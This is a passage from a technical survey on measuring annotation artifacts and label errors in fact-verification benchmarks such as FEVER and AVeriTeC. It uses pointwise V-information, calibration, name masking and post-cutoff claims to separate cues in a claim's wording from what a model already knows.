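Training a claim-only model on the same data would show whether negation makes refuted claims easy to classify. If it does, the average PVI of the claim alone should be clearly higher for refuted claims than label frequency would produce, and the gain from adding evidence should be correspondingly small. Balancing the training labels first would give all three classes the same maximum PVI. Replacing only the null model with a balanced one would not be enough, because the full-input model would still be biased towards the common label.

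### Wrong labels among the NEI claims

Drchal and colleagues also had people check 50 claims per class. In English FEVER-NLI, they found that 38.8% of the checked NEI claims were mislabelled. This matches 19 out of 49, so they probably left one claim out. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 53%, but even 26% is high.

In the original FEVER, Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples across all labels and found 91.2% of them annotated correctly. Much of the difference probably comes from how FEVER-NLI adds texts. Because FEVER supplies no evidence for NEI claims, someone building a dataset of pairs has to add a text, and the natural choice is one that resembles the claim. If that text supports or refutes the claim, the NEI label is wrong for that pair, even though the annotator wasn't careless. For example, a claim about where an actor was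 born might be NEI because the annotator missed the right page, and an automatic search might then supply that page.

Errors on this scale could explain the weak NEI scores. If the correctly labelled NEI examples had the same remaining surprise as the other two classes, 0.28 bits, their PVI would average 2.46 bits. For the whole class to average 1.12, the mislabelled 38.8% would have to average about −1.0 bits, which means a typical probability of 0.08 for the NEI label. A model could plausibly give the label a probability that low when the text settles the claim.

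The mislabelled examples might also account for a good part of the negative scores. If 15% of the test set is labelled NEI and 38.8% of those labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples make up 5.8% of the test set, while 9.5% of the test set scores below zero. The mislabelled examples probably don't all score below zero, because the model was trained on pairs with the same fault and may have learned that a text that seems to settle the claim is sometimes labelled NEI. Since the label is rare, a probability just over 0.15 is enough for a positive score.

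Such examples also complicate the search for claims that reveal their own verdict. A negative score on one of them is a sign that the label and the text disagree, and has nothing to do with the claim's wording. The lowest-scoring examples that Drchal and colleagues print don't help separate the two causes of negative scores in FEVER, because they come from QACG-EN, where a program wrote the claims.

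### The Czech translation

The Czech version of FEVER-NLI has a mean PVI of 0.65 bits, and 23% of its scores are negative, more than twice the English share. If its labels have the 61/24/15 mix, the null model's average surprisal is 1.34 bits. The English text then reduces this by about 64% and the Czech text by about 49%.

Faulty translation is one likely cause of the low Czech scores. A translated pair keeps its English label, so if the translation drops a negation or changes a name in the claim but not in the evidence, the label no longer fits. XLM-RoBERTa may also handle Czech less well than English, which could lower the scores even if the labels are correct. PVI measures information that a given model can use, so low scores alone don't show which problem is present. Testing a second model with better Czech would help separate the two, because scores should rise for sound examples but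 stay low or fall further for wrongly translated ones.

The lower Czech average also does not show whether the translation has fewer cues than the original. Translation could remove a cue by rendering "yet to" and "failed to" in several ways, or strengthen one by turning different English phrases into the same negated verb. The score would combine either effect with everything else the text contributes.

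### From accuracy to bits

The earlier results on VitaminC, FEVEROUS, FaVIQ and MultiFC are accuracies for whole datasets and do not include scores for individual claims. For FEVER, however, accuracy allows a rough estimate of how much of the average score comes from the claim alone, which the null model cannot isolate.

Thorne and Vlachos's RoBERTa models labelled 61.5% of FEVER claims correctly without the evidence and 88.9% with it, on data where the three labels were equally frequent. Converting these accuracies into bits requires an assumption about the probabilities the model assigns. It could give its chosen label a probability equal to its accuracy on every claim and divide the rest evenly between the other two labels. Alternatively, it could give the correct label a probability of 1 on some claims and give all three labels equal probability on the others.

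| Assumption | Claim alone | Claim and evidence | Average evidence gain | Share from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally sure of every answer | 0.24 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.73 bits | 25% |
| Certain of some, guessing on the rest | 0.67 bits | 1.32 bits | 0.65 bits | 51% |

Real models are presumably in between, so the wording of the claims would supply a quarter to a half of the information RoBERTa could use in FEVER. These estimates are for models whose confidence matches their accuracy, and the true share could fall outside this range.

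The average evidence gain is similar in both rows, but the scores for individual claims are very different. If the claim-only model is equally sure of every answer, its probabilities never exceed 0.615, and a threshold of 0.80 flags nothing. If it is certain of 42% of the claims and guesses on the rest, the same threshold flags that 42%. The two accuracies are compatible with both cases, so counting the suspect claims in FEVER requires the probabilities that a claim-only model gives for each claim.

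## How far a single score can be trusted

Accuracy depends only on which label a model ranks first, while PVI and evidence gain depend on the probability it assigns to the correct label. Two models that predict the same label for every claim can therefore produce very different scores for the same claim, and a change in training can move a claim over the threshold for being treated as suspect without changing any predicted labels.

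### Overconfident models

Large neural classifiers tend to be overconfident. Drchal and colleagues often saw confidence above 99% in preliminary experiments, although their best model for English FEVER-NLI reached an F1 of only 84.7. They found it critical to correct this before calculating PVI, and did so with temperature scaling, choosing the temperature T that gave the lowest average surprisal on the development set.

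Suppose a model gives its preferred label a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly between the other two labels. Setting T to about 2.5 lowers the 0.99 to 0.80. If the null model gives each label a probability of one third, the scores in bits change as follows.

| Quantity | Preferred label at 0.99 | Preferred label at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| PVI if the preferred label is correct | 1.570 | 1.263 |
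| PVI if it is wrong | −6.059 | −1.737 |
| Most that evidence could add to a correct claim-only answer | 0.014 | 0.322 |

Scaling lowers the PVI of a claim the model gets right by 0.3 bits and raises the PVI of one it gets wrong by 4.3 bits. If the model is right about 80% of the claims, its average PVI rises from 0.04 bits, which would make the input look almost useless, to 0.66 bits, even though its answers stay the same.

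Overconfidence in the claim-only model can also reverse the sign of the evidence gain. If the full-input model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, the gain is −0.14 bits when the claim-only model gives that label 0.99, and +0.17 bits when it gives 0.80. The claim-only model therefore needs its own temperature. Without one, it may also pass a threshold of 0.80 on many claims where it is little better than guessing.

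Temperature scaling is consistent with the definition of V-information, which uses the model with the lowest average surprise. Dividing the outputs by T is equivalent to shrinking the weights of the network's last layer, so the scaled model still belongs to the family V.

Some other adjustments don't fit the definition of V-information. Frey and Ethayarajh found that Etsy listings created after ChatGPT's release contain more usable information about whether an AI agent would select them. With four different prompts and labels balanced by discarding examples, the increase was between 0.08 and 0.12 bits. When they instead gave the rarer label more weight in training, it was between 0.20 and 0.25 bits. They rejected the larger figures because weighted training no longer minimises average surprise, as the definition requires. Discarding examples to balance FEVER's training set would leave about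 89,000 of its 145,449 claims.

*Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) found that temperature scaling in question answering moved the confidence of all answers towards the model's overall accuracy. Right and wrong answers ended up with similar confidence, so the model was well calibrated on average but its confidence hardly helped to tell them apart. If this happened to a claim-only model for FEVER, few claims would pass a threshold of 0.80, however many cues the dataset had. A low count of flagged claims is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has few cues, unless the calibrated probabilities are well spread out.

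### Training too long or on too little data

When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models on SNLI for ten passes, V-information fell well before accuracy did. The four models' estimates on the test set were similar for the first three passes, then diverged and declined. The scores of individual examples also changed. BERT's scores after one pass correlated at 0.91 with its scores after two passes, but at only 0.76 with those after ten.

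It therefore matters which version of a model researchers keep. Drchal and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps, or about four passes over FEVER-NLI, and kept the version with the best accuracy on the development set. That version may not have the best probabilities, though temperature scaling should correct much of the error. They trained the null model in the same way, but accuracy is not a useful way to choose between versions of a null model, which gives the same answer to every input. Its accuracy stays the same as long as it ranks the same label first, even if the frequencies it has learned are wrong. Choosing the version with the lowest average surprise avoids both problems. *The Gray Area* stopped after three passes, which seems prudent given the results on SNLI, and took its label frequencies directly from the data.

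A small dataset can also make the estimate of V-information inaccurate. Xu and colleagues proved bounds on how far the estimate can be from the true value, and these bounds are tighter for large datasets and simple model families. A larger model may be able to use more of the information in a text, but the estimate is then less certain for the same number of examples.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest training on growing fractions of the data to see whether the estimate levels off. On SNLI, 80% of the training data gave the same average estimate as all of it. If the estimate is still rising when all the data are used, the dataset is probably too small for that model.

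Dataset size can also distort comparisons. Drchal and colleagues cut their generated English dataset to the size of FEVER-NLI, and its mean PVI fell from 0.93 to 0.87 bits, almost the same as FEVER-NLI's 0.86. Cutting the generated Czech dataset lowered its mean from 0.81 to 0.74. Less training data probably explains part of both drops, but the cuts also changed the mix of labels, which alone can change the average.

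Averages over few claims are uncertain even if the models are good. In Frey and Ethayarajh's data, the scores of single listings had a standard deviation of about 0.87 bits, so the mean of 100 scores has a margin of error of about ±0.17 bits. That is too wide to detect most of the differences between labels or datasets that researchers would want to study.

### Agreement between runs and models

Ethayarajh and colleagues found correlations above 0.80 between the scores that different models gave to the same SNLI examples. The correlations were 0.88 to 0.90 between four training runs of BERT that differed only in their random seed. For CoLA, the grammaticality dataset, correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65.

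A correlation of 0.88 between runs still allows large differences on a single claim. If the scores in each run have a standard deviation of one bit, the differences between runs have a standard deviation of about half a bit at that correlation, and a full bit at a correlation of 0.50. A claim with an evidence gain near a cut-off of 0.2 bits could easily fall on the other side of it in the next run.

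Scores from different training runs agree less on CoLA because models can extract less information from it. Each score is the sum of a true score, which depends on the example, and a random error from training. If the errors have a variance of 0.1 and the true scores have a variance of 0.8, the correlation between two runs is 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89. If the true scores have a variance of only 0.1, the correlation is 0.50. In a dataset with no usable information, every true score is zero, so the correlation should be close to zero. CoLA is also much smaller than SNLI, which may have increased the errors.

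Scores are harder to trust on a carefully made benchmark. When claims contain fewer cues, a claim-only model finds less usable information, so noise makes up more of its scores. On VitaminC's real edits, a claim-only model did no better than always giving the most common label. If some of those claims scored as easy to judge without evidence in one training run, many of those scores would probably be due to chance. A small benchmark such as SciFact, with 1,409 claims, also gives models little to learn from.

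Averaging each claim's score over several training runs makes it more reliable. In the example with a correlation of 0.50, the correlation between two five-run averages would be 0.83. It seems best to vary the data split as well as the seed, and to flag only claims that look suspicious in most runs. Repeated runs can't remove errors that every run shares, such as those caused by wrong labels in the training data.

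Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect the examples as well as the models. Lu and colleagues compared BERT's PVI with how much five human annotators agreed on each label, and found correlations of 0.34 on SNLI and 0.32 on MultiNLI. These correlations are weak, but examples with more agreement tend to be easier for BERT.

### Dependence on the model and the data

The models that agreed so well on SNLI were BERT, DistilBERT, BART and GPT-2, all small and built on similar principles. Ethayarajh and colleagues give this similarity as a reason for the agreement. A flag from one of these models may not hold for a much larger one, which might use a cue that they miss or have already learned in training whether the claim is true.

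Even the same network can score a claim very differently after training on different data. One of Drchal and colleagues' generated claims is "Verkhnii Turiv belonged to Turka Raion until July 2020", and its evidence has nearly the same wording. Its PVI is −4.28 bits, the lowest of any supported claim in the English sample they checked by hand. Yet their model trained on all four languages gave the correct label a probability of 0.611. A probability that high can't produce a score below −0.71 bits, so the −4.28 must come from another model, presumably the one trained only on the English claims.

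Averages over a whole dataset are more robust, at least in direction. Frey and Ethayarajh scored the same 19,898 listings with three language models and found an increase after ChatGPT's release with each. The increase was 0.096 bits for Qwen3-8B, 0.143 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.166 for Gemma-3-12B, so the largest estimate was 1.7 times the smallest.

PVI also assumes that the training examples and the scored examples come from the same distribution. *R2VC* (2026), a fact-checking system, is trained on VitaminC and tested on FEVER. This is a sensible way to test whether a system works on new data, but it would be a poor way to find FEVER's artifacts, because a claim-only model trained on VitaminC would learn few of FEVER's cues. Such a model would give unremarkable scores to the FEVER claims whose wording most strongly reveals their labels.

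### Prompts instead of trained models

Training several models repeatedly takes a lot of compute, especially if the models are large. Lu and colleagues' in-context PVI replaces the two fine-tuned models with two prompts to one language model, one with the inputs and one with only the labels. They chose the solved examples for the prompts at random from the training set, with an average of at least one per label. Estimating evidence gain instead would require the second prompt to contain the claims without their evidence.

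Lu and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-2 with 125 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on seven datasets, none of them for fact verification. When they changed the solved examples, the correlation between old and new scores had a median of 0.71 and an average of 0.55, and it was below 0.3 in 22.9% of comparisons. When they changed the number of examples, the median was 0.74 and the average was 0.44, with 29.9% of comparisons below 0.3. The scores were fairly stable in most cases, but in a sizeable minority the old and new scores were only weakly related, if at all.

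The paper nevertheless calls the scores "quite stable", because an analysis of variance found no significant difference between sets of examples. That test compares the mean score under each set. Two sets could have the same mean but rank the inputs in opposite orders, so the test doesn't show that the score for a single claim is stable.

Scores agreed more closely between models with similar designs and training data, and larger models gave more believable scores. For most models with fewer than seven billion parameters, inputs that human annotators agreed on tended to score lower, the reverse of what one would expect. GPT-3's scores correlated with human agreement about as well as fine-tuned BERT's on MultiNLI (0.22 and 0.23) but less well on SNLI (0.17 and 0.37). Lu and colleagues recommend ordinary PVI for models small enough to fine-tune.

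Small changes to a prompt can also change a score. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied one character in the prompt, and one model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, ranged from 77.6% to 82.6%. The underlying probabilities may have shifted on many more questions, because accuracy changes only when the model's preferred answer changes.

Results on fact verification are more encouraging. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, gave models nine solved examples and then repeated the test with four other sets of examples. GPT-4o's F1 stayed between 86.4 and 87.4, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's stayed between 73.4 and 75.1. But these scores are for a whole dataset and don't show how much the probabilities for single claims moved.

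Work with newer models has mostly still used fine-tuning to calculate PVI. Frey and Ethayarajh used GPT-5-mini to decide which listings an agent would select, but calculated PVI with fine-tuned open models because they couldn't train GPT-5-mini. They couldn't have used in-context PVI with GPT-5-mini either, because its interface doesn't return token probabilities. *The Gray Area* fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model from 2019.

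*PromptNCE* (2026) is closer to Lu and colleagues' approach. It prompts language models for probability estimates and uses them to calculate pointwise mutual information, PVI's counterpart in Shannon's theory. It tests five ways of prompting against values derived from human data, including asking for the value directly and asking separately for the probabilities with and without the other text. This could allow scoring with models that don't reveal their token probabilities. However, it is meant to estimate how informative two texts are about each other in general, while PVI measures the information a particular model can use.

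### Low scores and wrong labels

A low PVI can mean that the model couldn't work out the answer, or that it could and the recorded label is wrong.

The lowest-scoring claims that Drchal and colleagues print from their generated English data are a good example of the mixture. Besides the claim about Verkhnii Turiv, which has the right label, there are three others:

- "The special elections held in Maryland were on January 1, 1823" scores −5.36. Its label is REFUTED, but the evidence gives exactly that date. The program had tried to make the claim false by replacing "1823" with another date from the same passage.
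- "The Confederate volunteer companies occupied the Civil War" scores −3.08. It is also labelled REFUTED, but it makes no sense.
- A claim that someone called Meredith sought the Republican nomination in 1972 scores −7.94, the lowest of all. Its label, NEI, is correct, because the evidence is about another Republican and never mentions Meredith.

Anyone who deleted the lowest scorers as errors would lose two sound claims out of four, including the one with the lowest score.

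Treating low-scoring examples as valuable hard cases is also risky. Lu and colleagues put the lowest-scoring training example for each label into GPT-3's prompt, on the theory that a model learns most from difficult cases. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 73.8% on MultiNLI and from 67.0% to 69.8% on SNLI, but fell from 75.7% to 72.3% on CoLA. They suspect wrong labels caused the drop. One of the CoLA examples was "John wrote books", which the dataset marks as unacceptable English.

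Seo and colleagues measured how often such labels occur in fact-verification benchmarks. They took 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including SciFact, and reduced the labels to two, supported or not supported by the document. Four language models then judged every example. If at least one model disagreed with the label, a language model ran three checks on the disagreeing model's reasoning. Two people examined the example if the reasoning passed all three.

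People then read the remaining 344 examples. They judged 159 ambiguous and 117 mislabelled, and found that the model was wrong on the other 68. At least 9.1% of the whole collection was ambiguous and about 6.7% mislabelled (the paper's introduction gives 6.6%). Seo and colleagues selected these examples by disagreement and did not calculate PVI, but confident disagreement with the label also produces a very low PVI score. Only a third of the disagreements that survived their checks came from clear labelling errors. The annotators initially agreed on just 52.4% of the examples, so reading a suspicious claim doesn't always settle what is wrong with it.

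The percentages don't carry over to the original benchmarks because Seo and colleagues had already used a language model to remove unverifiable statements, about 42% of the examples, and had balanced the labels. They also warn that they did not read the remaining examples, so some errors probably went unnoticed.

ClearFacts is a benchmark created by correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples. The table shows how this changed the macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) and the ranking of the top five models from 2024 and early 2025. MiniCheck is a small model trained specially for fact verification, while the others are general models that received no solved examples.

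| Model | F1 before | Rank before | F1 on ClearFacts | Rank on ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

Correcting problems in about 16% of the examples raised every model's score, but o1 gained 12.7 points and MiniCheck only 7.8. MiniCheck seemed slightly better than o1 before the corrections and was more than four points worse afterwards.

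MiniCheck also did best on the ambiguous examples, with an F1 of 30.9 compared with 9.4 for o1. Seo and colleagues suggest that scores on these examples are low because benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently. The way the examples were selected probably explains much of it, since an example could enter this group only if a leading language model's verdict had differed from its label. Models that reason like the four used for the selection would therefore do badly on it.

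The same selection may have favoured some models in the new ranking. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the comparison to avoid bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them. Human reviewers confirmed each correction, so the new labels are probably better than the old ones, but the reviewers saw only examples where at least one of the four models had disagreed with the label. Wrong labels that all four models accepted remain in ClearFacts, where they count against any model that gets those examples right.

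## Claims a language model already knows to be true or false

Even a reliable score does not show why a model can judge a claim without evidence. A claim-only model might give REFUTED a probability of 0.95 for FEVER's claim "Southpaw hasn't been released yet" because it has learned that "hasn't" and "yet" usually occur in refuted claims, or because it has stored the fact that the film came out in 2015. Either way, if the three labels are balanced, the claim alone scores 1.51 bits and the evidence can add at most 0.07.

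Only the cue is an annotation artifact, because it comes from how annotators wrote the claims. The release date is parametric knowledge, which the model would have even if FEVER didn't exist. The cue is available to every model trained on the dataset, but parametric knowledge differs between models, so a 2026 model may be able to judge a claim without the evidence that a 2018 model needed.

In 2019, Schuster and colleagues used random word representations to estimate the role of knowledge. This method does not work for modern language models, because resetting one in the same way would remove its ability to read as well as its knowledge. Researchers have to change the claim or compare different models instead.

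| Test | If a cue gives the verdict away | If the model remembers the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt a model instead of fine-tuning it | Confidence falls | Confidence stays high |
| Mask the names in the claim | Confidence stays high | Confidence falls |
| Fine-tune a model older than the event | Confidence stays high | Confidence falls |
| Change the fact but keep the wording | The verdict stays the same | The verdict changes |

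### Fine-tuned and prompted claim-only models

A claim-only model fine-tuned on a benchmark can learn the cues from thousands of labeled claims. A model prompted without examples can't learn them, so it has to rely mainly on its knowledge and on how plausible the claim sounds. In-context PVI is an intermediate case, since the labeled examples in the prompt may reveal a strong cue.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, used prompting in this way for natural language inference. Without any training, they asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They also paired the hypotheses with random premises that almost never entailed them. The models were about twice as likely to wrongly predict entailment if they had judged the hypothesis true, so knowledge alone can lead a model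 to disregard the premise. McKenna and colleagues suspect that knowledge also helped the hypothesis-only models that earlier researchers had trained. If so, those models' scores reflect both cues and knowledge.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) reports an extreme case of this effect. It measured how well GPT-3.5 separated entailments from other pairs, and the normalised score was 82.0 on examples where the model's memory agreed with the correct label and 0.0 where the two conflicted.

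Comparing a fine-tuned claim-only model with a prompted one gives an estimate of how much training on the benchmark adds for each claim. If the prompted model gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.50 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.95, training has added 0.93 bits, and a cue is the likely source. If the prompted model already gives 0.95, training has added nothing, but the claim may still contain a cue. A model that has learned about Southpaw from other text will give the correct label a high probability with or without fine-tuning, even though the claim's wording also gives the verdict away. The comparison therefore finds cues in unfamiliar claims but can miss them when the model has already learned the relevant facts.

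Fine-tuning also teaches a model the label frequencies, which are easy to mistake for cues. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that, without evidence, GPT-4o judged 53.2% of AVeriTeC claims correctly, Qwen3-4B 52.0% and GPT-4o mini 46.8%, compared with 76.4% for a system that searches the web. The paper takes the three models' scores as a sign that they know a fair amount about the claims. But always answering "refuted" scores 62% on AVeriTeC's test set, so a fine-tuned model could probably beat all three just by learning the most common label. Balancing the labels removes this advantage.

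In the deletion experiment by Deng and colleagues, fine-tuning on FEVER also made Llama 3.1 8B keep much more of its accuracy without the cited evidence. The lack of NEI examples in its training is a more likely reason than FEVER's cues, because the fine-tuned version also kept 90% or more of its accuracy on three other datasets, including SciFact, where those cues should matter much less.

### Masking names and using an older model as a control

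In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tested how much a prompted model's verdicts depend on names. They took the 2,795 AVeriTeC claims labelled supported or refuted and asked Qwen3-14B to answer "True" or "False" using only its own knowledge. They then replaced only the names, places and dates with placeholders and asked again. Their software found nothing to mask in 241 claims, so the comparison covers 2,554.

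| Measure | Original claims | Names masked | Always "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| Supported claims judged true | 42.1% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Refuted claims judged false | 84.6% | 93.7% | 100% |

Masking names lowered accuracy by only three points because the model lost about 238 correct verdicts on supported claims but gained about 158 on refuted ones. The change in accuracy therefore understates how much names affect the model's verdicts.

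One supported claim states that Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19. Masking lowered the probability of "True" from 1.00 to 0.00. But the software mistook COVID-19 for a person, so the masked claim states that an unnamed country has developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. It would be reasonable to reject that claim even for a model that had never seen the original. Masking removes information that any reader would need, so a fall in confidence doesn't prove that the model had memorised the outcome.

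To account for this, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. It can't remember the outcomes of those claims, so any change must come from the masking itself. Its share of supported claims judged true rose from 39.4% to 68.6%. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the control's fall from Qwen's:

(0.421 − 0.131) − (0.394 − 0.686) = 0.582

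The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.533 to 0.630. Phi-4, another recent model, behaved like Qwen, with a fall from 27.7% to 3.9%.

The control shows that placeholders don't push every model towards "False", so Qwen's fall isn't an automatic effect of masking. But it doesn't show that memory accounts for 58 points. Half of that estimate comes from GPT-2-XL's shift towards "True", which Lu and Setiawan say is unrelated to the content of the claims. Subtracting this shift assumes that Qwen would have shifted by the same amount if it had no memory of the events, and there is little reason to expect this of two such different models. GPT-2-XL also had little ability to distinguish true claims from false ones, so masking could not have reduced that ability much. Its accuracy was 60.6%, below that of always answering "refuted", and it labelled about 39% of supported claims true but also about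 29% of refuted ones.

Lu and Setiawan therefore added a check that doesn't depend on the control. If masking only moved a model towards its default answer, the probability of "True" should fall about equally for supported and refuted claims. For Qwen it fell by 0.279 on supported claims and 0.089 on refuted ones, a difference of 0.190. The difference was 0.175 for phi-4 and 0.009 for GPT-2-XL.

This evidence is better but also flawed, because Qwen judged only 15.4% of refuted claims true to begin with, so that share could not fall far. In relative terms, the share judged true fell by 69% for supported claims and 59% for refuted ones, a much smaller contrast than the absolute one. Qwen probably lost some real ability to tell true claims from false ones and also shifted towards answering "False" in general.

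Some of that ability comes from background knowledge that was available before the event, rather than from memory of the outcome. A name in the claim can be enough for the model to recall what a politician usually says or whether a country has a vaccine industry. A better control would be a model as capable as Qwen but trained only on text from before the claims.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) offers another possible control. It trains models on anonymised text, so they learn language but few facts. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.9% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, while the same model trained on ordinary text scored 34.7%. These two models differ much less from each other than Qwen and GPT-2-XL do. If researchers fine-tuned the knowledgeless model on a benchmark's claims, any accuracy above the majority-class baseline would have to come mostly from cues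 and general plausibility.

Masking can also reveal cues if researchers apply it to a fine-tuned claim-only model, which Lu and Setiawan didn't do. If the model still confidently predicts "refuted" when the claim is only that an unnamed film "hasn't been released yet", the wording is enough to produce that prediction. Names in the training claims should be masked too, because unfamiliar placeholders could otherwise change the model's answers.

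Removing knowledge from inside a model is harder. Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal representations of the claims and measured how well its input predicted a short description of what later happened. Narrowing the representation from eight numbers to one reduced this measure from 0.268 to 0.057, but the classifier's macro F1 also fell, from 0.626 to 0.492. They conclude that some of the knowledge can't be removed without removing the verdict. The measure partly reflects the verdict itself, since 41% of the descriptions contained the kind of verdict or negation words they had tried to exclude.

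### Changing the fact but keeping the wording

Replacing a name with another real name avoids the odd sentences that masking produces. McKenna and colleagues changed "India exports tons of rice", which entails that India exports rice, to say that Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies. The entailment still holds, but a model is unlikely to have memorized anything about those exports.

The same idea works for claims alone. The test set that Schuster and colleagues wrote by hand includes "Tim Roth is an English actor" and "Tim Roth is an American actor". A claim-only model that relies on sentence patterns should rate these about equally likely to be true, while one that has learned Roth's nationality should rate the English version higher. The test needs many replacements, because "American" may itself be a weak cue.

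Schuster and colleagues paired each claim with evidence that supports it and evidence that refutes it, so that the claim alone could not predict the label. BERT's accuracy on supported and refuted claims fell from 86.2% on FEVER's development set to 58.3% on the new pairs. The drop shows that BERT didn't compare claim and evidence properly, but it would fail in the same way whether it relied on memory or on cues in the claim.

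Altering the evidence has become less reliable with larger models, because some of them detect the change. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes answers that report the altered value, give the true one and say that the source seems wrong. Such answers almost never occurred with models of up to seven billion parameters, but they made up a quarter of the cases for Qwen2.5-14B. A test that counts only whether the model followed the passage or its memory cannot classify them.

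For claims about statistics, researchers can hide the number and ask the model to supply it. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which gave the exact value for 2.0% of the claims. Recognising a correct number is easier than producing it, so this may understate what the model knows. The paper therefore also tested whether the model could recognise complete claims as true. It used only true claims because a model can reject a false claim without knowing the fact. On AVeriTeC, Qwen3-14B rejected 93.7% of refuted claims even with the names masked, so its correct "False" verdicts are weak evidence that it remembered the facts.

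### New claims that depend on old facts

Using claims published after a model's training ended seems a simpler way to exclude the model's prior knowledge. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works. It compares 491 claims from AVeriTeC's development set, the latest from October 2020, with ClaimReview2025Q4, 901 English claims collected for the paper from fact-checks published between October and December 2025.

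They asked six models to write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory. GPT-4o-Mini then extracted the evidence statements from this article and from the one that journalists had written. An algorithm paired the statements one to one to make the total similarity as high as possible, which gives each claim a score:

s = (1 / |E|) · max Σ f(ẽ, e)

E is the set of statements in the journalists' article, and f(ẽ, e) is the similarity between a model's statement ẽ and the journalists' statement e it is paired with. The total is divided by the number of statements in E, so every one the model fails to reproduce lowers the score.

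He and colleagues used three versions of f. The first, METEOR, mainly measures shared words, and they flagged a claim if it scored at least 0.25. The other two compare meaning using embeddings from Gemma-Emb-0.3B and Qwen3-Emb-0.6B, with a threshold of 0.6. They chose 0.6 because it gave the best agreement with two annotators' judgements of 180 claims, at 75.6% for Gemma and 82.2% for Qwen.

Average scores were lower on the new claims for every model and measure, by 3 to 5 points with METEOR and 6 to 11 with the others. Even so, all three measures flagged between 17% and 29% of the new claims. The table also gives each model's accuracy on the new claims when it could search the web as part of DEFAME, a fact-checking system.

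| Model | Knowledge ends | New claims flagged | Accuracy, flagged | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.1% | 61.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | October 2023 | 23.0% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Gemini-3.0-Pro | January 2025 | 22.9% | 71.4% | 60.9% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | January 2025 | 20.1% | 74.6% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | unknown | 20.3% | 57.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | unknown | 29.3% | 74.6% | 63.7% |

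He and colleagues looked closely at four claims that all three measures flagged for all six models, and found two causes. Some new claims simply concern old facts. One, published in November 2025, is about a law on emergency care that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986, and another is about a town that cancelled its fireworks in 2022 for the sake of a walrus. Other claims are new, but a model can judge them by combining older facts. Barron Trump was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30, so a claim that he had announced a Senate run for 2028 looks false. (Strictly, his age would stop him from serving but not from making an announcement, so the model is partly judging plausibility.)

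The flags are only a rough measure of knowledge, since GPT-4o-Mini has the earliest cutoff of the four models with known dates but the most flagged claims, while GPT-5.2 has the latest cutoff and the fewest. Similarity to the journalists' article probably depends on a model's writing style as well as its knowledge. Qwen3.5's cutoff is not public, so its 29.3% may also include events covered in its training data.

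All six models were more accurate on their flagged claims, by 5 to 11 points, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Memory probably helped the models search. Qwen3.5 switched to a different aspect of the topic 0.89 times per flagged claim, compared with 1.24 times per other claim. But well-known facts are also easier to find on the web, so a model with no memory of them would probably still show part of the gap.

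*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann et al., 2026) compares claims from before and after each model's training cutoff. Without web search, the models' average squared error was about 0.6 on the earlier claims and over 0.8 on the later ones, on a scale where verdicts run from −1 to 1, so knowledge of past events improves scores on older claims. But Gemini 3 Pro correctly judged 81.9% of the claims from the last quarter of 2025 without search, on a benchmark where about half the claims are true.

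Old facts and the wording of the claims may each explain some of that result. Fact-checkers rarely publish reviews of true claims, so Rothermel and colleagues had language models rewrite false claims as true ones. They warn that some of the rewritten claims are wordy or unnatural, which could let a model identify them as true. A claim's publication date does not prevent a model from using such cues or judging by general plausibility.

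*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a set of 335 search questions, requires each question to depend on a fact that is both obscure and from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% of these questions correctly, while the best model answered 44.5% within four attempts on BrowseComp, an older set. The same filter would probably remove most of the claims in a claim-verification benchmark that a model already knows to be true or false, but scores would not fall as low because a model can guess between two or three labels.

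### Whether using knowledge is a fault

Deng and colleagues (2026) count it as a fault if a model keeps its verdict after losing the evidence, whereas Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, count it as a merit if a model keeps a correct verdict when it receives false evidence. They asked seven models to judge claims repeatedly without evidence, then showed them altered evidence. Of the claims each model had consistently judged correctly without evidence, DeepSeek-v3 kept its verdict on 71.7% and Llama3-8B on 30.0%.

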